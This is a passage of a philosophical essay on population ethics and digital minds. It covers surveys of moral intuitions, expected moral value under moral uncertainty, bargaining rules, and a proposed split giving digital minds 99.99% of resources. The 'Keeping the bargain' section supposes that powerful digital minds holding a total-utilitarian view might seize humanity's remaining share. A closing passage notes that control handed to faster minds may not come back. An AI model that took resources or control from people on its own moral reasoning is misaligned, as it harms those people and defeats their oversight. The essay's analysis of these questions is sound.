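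Tetlock and colleagues think that people express outrage partly to assure themselves and others that they are loyal to their community's values. In the hospital experiment, people who had read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.88 out of 7) than people who had read the tragic version (4.06), even though they had done nothing wrong themselves and had only read about Robert's decision. If outrage serves this purpose, its intensity is a poor guide to whether the judgement behind it is correct. It also doesn't show how much people would give up, since, as Tetlock and colleagues note, people who claim to value something infinitely may not choose accordingly.

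### What people think about extra lives

Johnny already exists, so these experiments don't show what people think about creating someone new. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report nine experiments with 5,776 participants, including two on this question. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, who would be either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. In the other, 369 people judged a similar addition to an empty world or to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. A rating of 4 means no better or worse, and 7 means much better.

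| Starting world | Add a happy person | Add an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought adding a happy person was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. This counts against the idea that Narveson's neutrality and the procreation asymmetry are common sense. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple considering another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's possible happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, and only 15% thought suffering alone was.

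A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people find it very hard to set aside the good that a happy child does for its parents and society. This could well have raised the ratings, but it is a less convincing explanation for the empty world, where the happy person got the highest rating of all even though there was nobody else to benefit.

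Other answers in the same research are hard to fit into one theory. Participants judged a whole population in which some people felt as if they were falling in love and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. They considered this world better than nothing only if at least about 76% of its people were happy. When the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, the figure was still 62%. Suffering therefore counted for more than happiness here, but not when participants judged adding one person. In another study, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. When asked for the ideal size of a civilisation where everybody was unhappy, the median participant said 100, and it is hard to see why the answer wasn't zero.

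Caviola and colleagues also found that participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. That gives some support to critics who say our first reactions are unreliable, though it doesn't show that more reflection would lead everyone to accept the total view.

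### Attitudes to digital minds

Harris and Anthis reviewed the literature on artificial entities and found few studies of public attitudes. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) have since reported what they call the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI, from 3,500 responses in the United States in 2021 and 2023. Americans showed more moral concern for AI than the researchers had predicted, but expressing concern in a survey requires no sacrifice.

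Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, describe a further wave from late 2024. They surveyed 1,099 people from a nationally representative panel and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants. In the panel, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. On Prolific, 57% did, and people there also expressed less moral concern for AI than the panel did.

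Support for a ban is ambiguous, because a ban would appeal both to people who want to protect humans from AIs and to people who don't want AIs to suffer. But the survey suggests that doubt about whether AIs could have feelings is widespread. Only 35% of the panel thought sentient AI was possible, while 25% thought it wasn't and 40% weren't sure.

None of these studies asked people to divide resources between humans and emulations. A new study could use the sharing case, in which an official gives most of the electricity to 1,000 emulations rather than 100 humans. Researchers could change one detail at a time. If they replaced the emulations with 1,000 humans who had unusually low needs, any fall in outrage would suggest that loyalty to our species had caused some of the outrage. To measure the effect of doubt, they could tell some participants that the emulations certainly have feelings and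 others that experts disagree. To test whether people object to taking what belongs to humans, they could say that the electricity belongs to the humans in one version and comes from a newly discovered source in another. They could also vary whether the official talks about saving lives or using power efficiently.

Some participants should also read the reverse story, in which the humans keep everything and the emulations die. The researchers would need to ask everyone how they would divide the resources, since people can be furious at an official and still want to give the emulations a good deal. Preferably, the study would not rely on Prolific, because its users differed from the national panel on 82% of the questions in the 2024 survey.

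### Whether the outrage is only a bias

Critics of the outrage often blame our insensitivity to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If we are equally insensitive to the difference between a thousand emulations and a billion, we will underestimate what they stand to gain. This might explain why an enormous benefit doesn't reassure people, but not why they were angry to begin with, since readers object to the sacrifice for Nozick's utility monster even when it is a single individual.

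Bias in favour of our own species probably explains part of the outrage. It can't explain all of it, because we also object when a surgeon kills one human to save five others. Some people may also favour humans over emulations only because they are surer that humans feel something, which is not a bias.

Unfamiliarity seems a better explanation. People have similar needs, so somebody who claims to deserve your food because they would get a thousand times as much out of it is almost certainly wrong. It is sensible to have a firm rule against giving in to such claims, and to be angry with people who make them. But the rule might mislead us about emulations, whose claims could be true. People may also find it hard to accept those claims even for the sake of argument. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the imaginary civilisations had no problem with overpopulation, but several participants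 still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. People who agree to suppose that emulations have feelings may likewise still doubt it.

Defenders of the outrage reply that a moral theory should be tested against our firm judgements about cases. Utilitarians rely on such judgements too, as when they say that a world full of agony is worse than an empty one. They can't reject Nozick's judgement just because it is an intuition, or because evolution and culture helped to produce it, since the same is true of the belief that agony is bad. They have to show that Nozick's judgement is less reliable than the ones they want to keep.

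A reasonable compromise is to remove the features that make the outrage suspect and see which judgements still hold. Suppose the numbers are small, everyone involved is human and nobody doubts that they all have feelings. It still seems clearly wrong to kill 100 people so that 1,000 others, who are already comfortable, can be happier. We can be about as confident of this as of anything in ethics, and the judgement in Knutsson's case, that it would be wrong to kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, is similarly firm. But the belief that humans may keep their luxuries while emulations die fails this test, because if the emulations were human, most people would think they had a right to some of the electricity.

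Even the firm judgement is evidence only against theories that conflict with it. It counts heavily against the theory that we must always produce the greatest total welfare, but much less against the total view as a ranking of outcomes, because such a ranking doesn't by itself imply that anyone should force the sacrifice on others.

### Which of the four cases the outrage bears on

| Source of outrage | Costless creation | Costly creation | Replacement | Sharing |
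|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing or taking | No | Yes, if the humans don't agree | No | Yes, if humans lose what they own or need |
| Disloyalty to humans | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubt that digital minds feel | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing human lives | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Neglect of digital minds | No | No | No | Yes |

The outrage is most relevant to sharing, where either side might lose what it needs to live. In costly creation, the humans lose welfare but nobody dies, so only the objection to taking applies. The opposite outrage doesn't apply there, because the humans wrong nobody by declining to create the minds.

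Replacement takes nothing from anyone alive, so the comparison with pushing out Native Americans fails. Outrage at replacement has to come mainly from loyalty to humanity or from doubt that digital minds have feelings. Those may be good reasons to keep humanity going, but they are less widely shared than the objection to killing. Someone who is revolted by Nozick's utility monster can't assume that this revulsion also shows that peaceful replacement is wrong.

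If creating digital minds takes nothing from anyone, there is almost nothing to be outraged about. People might still feel uneasy because they expect the new minds to need human resources later, but that is a worry about sharing resources. The studies of adding happy people are more relevant here, and on average participants thought such additions made the world better. Anyone who counts the public's horror at the utility monster as evidence should give this result some weight too. It deserves only limited weight, though, because participants were adding one person rather than 1,000 digital minds, and they might have answered differently if they had seen where a long series of such additions could lead.

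## How to act while unsure whether possible minds count

Someone who has weighed the arguments may still be unsure whether possible minds count, but they can't avoid choosing, because declining to create digital minds is also a choice. Philosophers disagree about how our credences (degrees of confidence) in different moral views should guide what we do.

### Expected moral value

One proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People lock their bikes even when theft is unlikely, because losing a bike is much worse than turning a key. Similarly, we can calculate an option's expected moral value by multiplying its value on each moral view by our credence in that view and adding up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a version of this approach in *Moral Uncertainty*.

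In costly creation, 100 humans each fall from welfare 1 to 0.5, a loss of 50 units between them, so that 1,000 digital minds can live at 100 each. On the total view this is a gain of 99,950, and on a strong person-affecting view it is a loss of 50. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the person-affecting view. The expected value of creating the minds is

0.01 × 99,950 − 0.99 × 50 = 950

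So creation ranks higher, even though this person is 99% sure that it makes the world worse. Any credence in the total view above one in 2,000 would give the same ranking. This only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to take the 50 units by force.

### Greaves and Ord's result

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows that the total view tends to prevail in this way when populations are large enough. Suppose we could add one person with a modestly good life. On the average view, the addition matters less and less as the existing population grows. On presentist and necessitarian views, it doesn't matter at all. On the total view, its value equals the person's full welfare, however many others exist. So in a large enough population, the total view decides the matter even if our credence in it is tiny.

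The total view also prevails when we can reduce the risk of extinction or settle other planets, but for a different reason. On the total view, the stakes grow without limit as the number of possible future people increases. On the rival views, the sacrifice may be a net loss, but the size of that loss has a fixed limit.

Greaves and Ord estimate roughly when this would happen in practice. Suppose humanity could expect another million years with seven billion people per century, and everyone alive gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The net gain on the total view would be 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so only about 1% credence in the total view would be enough. Their figures for settling 100,000 planets give a ratio of 100 million to one.

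Greaves and Ord's result doesn't cover actualism, views on which some outcomes are incomparable (such as Bader's), or views on which A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. They also assume that we can compare the stakes on different views, using a scale that doesn't change as the population grows.

Critical-level views complicate the result, because their stakes also grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several such views has the same effect as holding a single view with the average critical level. With 1% credence in the total view and 1% in a view with a critical level of 0.1, the effective critical level is 0.05. Adding a million minds at welfare 0.01 then counts as a loss, but adding minds at welfare 100 is still an enormous gain.

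The strict asymmetry, which Greaves and Ord don't discuss, seems to escape their result as well. In the earlier example, a lab could create 990 happy minds and ten miserable ones, a gain of 98,000 on the total view and a loss of 1,000 on the strict asymmetry. With 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the asymmetry, the expected value is 980 − 990, or −10, so the lab shouldn't go ahead. Making the population a million times larger multiplies both figures by a million, so it doesn't change the decision, which depends here on the credences and the share of miserable lives.

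### Two objections to expected moral value

The sum of 950 assumes that a unit of welfare matters equally on both views. But a person-affecting theorist might think harming existing people matters far more than total utilitarians suppose. If the loss to the humans counted 21 times as much, the expected value would be negative. Some philosophers conclude that the views share no common scale and that the sum is meaningless.

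This seems too pessimistic for these two views. They differ only in whether possible people count too, and both give the same value to benefiting someone who already exists. That shared value is a natural way to set a common scale, and Greaves and Ord use it in their estimates. A common scale is much harder to find for the total view and the average view, or for the total view and an absolute prohibition.

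The other objection is that improbable views with huge stakes can dominate our decisions. If sacrificing the 50 units created a trillion minds instead of a thousand, a one-in-a-trillion credence in the total view would justify the sacrifice. The total view has a similar problem with risk. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View notes that, on the total view, guaranteed bliss across a billion galaxies is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of far more extensive suffering, if the remaining outcome is good enough. Someone who combines the two calculations could end up basing every decision on a remote possibility because of a theory they hardly believe.

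Greaves and Ord reply that anyone who knows the subject should have a credence in the total view above one in a trillion, and probably of at least 1%. At that level, following the total view is more like insuring a house than paying Pascal's mugger. They add that, in their realistic examples, the total view overrides only mild preferences. That is less true of costly creation, where everyone alive loses half their welfare, falling from 1 to 0.5. They also concede that their approach leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion for anyone with the slightest credence in the total view, and that it isn't unreasonable to reject the approach altogether.

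### The rivals on the same case

The simplest alternative is to follow the view we find most likely. In costly creation, that means leaving the minds uncreated. But Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that this rule's answer can depend on how finely we divide views. Suppose someone has 12% credence in the total view and 11% in each of eight slightly different person-affecting views. The total view is the most likely single view, so under this rule they should create the minds, even though they are 88% sure that doing so is worse. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it still ignores how much is at stake.

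We could instead scale the views so that the gap between the best and worst options is 1 on each. Creating the minds then scores 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98, and the humans should refuse. With two options, this method is equivalent to a vote weighted by credence. With more, it can give strange results. Suppose the humans could also torture themselves until each was at −100. Nobody wants this option, but including it widens the range on the person-affecting view so much that losing 50 units counts for very little, and creating the minds ranks best. We could avoid this by setting the scale over all possible options, but it is hard to say what those are.

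A third alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. Bostrom (2009) sketched this idea as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly right. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and vote as though a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The supposed lottery gives a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

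Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from economics instead. They measure how much each view gains compared with a fallback outcome, raise each gain to the power of the credence in that view, and choose the option for which the product of these numbers is highest. If there are only two options and the fallback is the worst result for each view, the formula selects a lottery between the options. In costly creation, the humans would have a 1% chance of having to create the minds.

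Bargaining makes more difference when there is something to trade. Suppose the humans could create only the first 100 minds, using spare machines, and would lose 0.4 units in all. Both sides would prefer this deal to the lottery. The person-affecting delegates would rather lose 0.4 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 0.5. The total view's delegate would rather have a certain gain of almost 10,000 than a 1% chance of gaining 99,950.

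| Rule | Create 1,000 minds or none | With the option of creating 100 cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected moral value | Create 1,000 | Create 1,000 |
| Most likely view | Create none | Create none |
| Equal scale, over these options | Create none | Create none |
| Parliament | Create none | Create 100 |
| Bargaining formula | 1% chance of creating 1,000 | Create 100 |

Creating 100 looks like the most sensible answer in the table, which counts in favour of bargaining. But the parliament reaches it only because the delegates don't know how the vote will really end. If they did, 99 of them would have no reason to bargain with the remaining one. It isn't obvious why a real person, who does know, should care what delegates who don't know would have agreed to. Newberry and Ord also admit that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes. Putting every decision of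 a lifetime into one negotiation would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result.

Another difficulty is deciding when the bargain takes place. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, an online essay, considers a deal that total utilitarians should arguably have made before anyone knew how large the universe was. They would have given up influence in a universe with modest resources in return for more influence in a much larger one. If our universe has modest resources, perhaps they should now act as though they had made that deal and let the other views decide. Few people would feel bound by a bargain nobody made, but a theory based on imaginary bargains needs to explain why this one doesn't count.

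Dividing resources avoids some of these difficulties. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a proposal that someone torn between two kinds of charity should split her donations in proportion to her credences. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) examines an approach that starts from such a split and then allows trades between the views. In costly creation, 1% of the 50 units would go to the total view, which pays for ten minds if each costs the same.

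Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the expected-value approach, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

### Giving digital minds 99.99% of everything

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way to divide resources that could do well on very different moral views. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Hong's square-root formula can produce the same split. The figures for the compromise are Shulman and Bostrom's, and the others are approximate.

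| Who gets the resources | Score on the total view | Score on an ordinary human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Near 0% | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

The compromise scores so well because the value of extra resources differs between the two standards. On the total view, twice the resources can support twice as many happy minds, so losing 0.01% of the resources loses about 0.01% of the value. But a human who already has an excellent life gains little from 10,000 times the resources.

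Leaving humans 0.01% of total wealth works only if digital minds make the world enormously richer. If total wealth grew 10,000-fold, that share would equal everything humanity has today. If total wealth grew a million-fold, humans would have 100 times what they have now. But if it only doubled, they would have 0.02% of their present wealth, and most would presumably die.

Even great wealth doesn't guarantee a score of 90%. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources added the same amount to human welfare. The compromise would give humans 0.01% of the resources, which is four tenfold steps below having everything, so it would score 90% only if having everything was worth forty steps. Shulman and Bostrom's figure therefore depends on human welfare almost ceasing to rise at some point as resources grow. This is plausible for someone who wants health, a long life and interesting company, but less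 so for someone who wants human descendants to fill the galaxy, because 0.01% of the resources would support only 0.01% as many of them.

The compromise also depends on how we handle moral uncertainty. If we weight each standard's percentage score by our credence in it, add the results, and take the human score to be 90%, the compromise is the best of the three policies when our credence in the total view is between about 9% and 99.99%. But percentages put both standards on the same scale, regardless of how much welfare is at stake. Suppose super-beneficiaries could get a trillion units of welfare from all the resources, while 100 humans would get 10,000 units from their 0.01%. Super-beneficiaries would get another 100 million units from that share. With a common unit of welfare and only 1% credence in the total view, maximising expected moral value would mean taking the humans' share too.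 Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to this result, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

### Keeping the bargain

Both sides have good reason to accept the compromise before anyone knows which will end up in control. If each has a 50% chance of taking everything, its expected score is only about 50%, while the compromise guarantees both far more. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise guards against moral error and respects people's disagreements. They would also include measures to prevent anyone from creating miserable minds very efficiently, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off, since such misery is bad on almost every view.

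Once one side has won, its reasons for keeping the agreement change. Humans might break it early, while they still control the hardware, by never creating the super-beneficiaries, which would raise their own score from 90% to 100%. Later, digital minds might be powerful enough to take the last 0.01%. Though tiny next to their wealth, that share would still produce 100 million units of welfare in the example, so a digital mind that accepted the total view might feel obliged to take it. An agreement that both sides welcomed at the start may therefore need institutions that can enforce it, or digital minds designed to want to keep it.

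### What can wait

Greaves and Ord are right that we can't postpone every decision until philosophers agree, but some decisions can wait more easily than others. If we don't create a happy digital mind this year, we can usually create one later. On the total view, even a long delay loses only a tiny part of a very long future. On a strong person-affecting view, the delay matters only if existing people lose something by it, for example because medical advances come too late for them.

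Creating digital minds is harder to reverse than not creating them, because shutting them down could mean killing them and no one can undo past suffering. This favours starting with a few minds and limiting how fast they can be copied. While there are few of them, a government can also change how it divides electricity or income from one year to the next.

Other choices could be permanent. If humanity dies out, there may be nobody able or willing to bring it back. If humans give control to minds that think thousands of times faster, humans probably can't take it back. Greaves and Ord imagine one settlement project starting a cascade that eventually reaches 100,000 planets, which might be impossible to stop after the first ships had left. An unbreakable ban on digital minds would also be permanent, and on the total view it could be one of the worst mistakes ever made.
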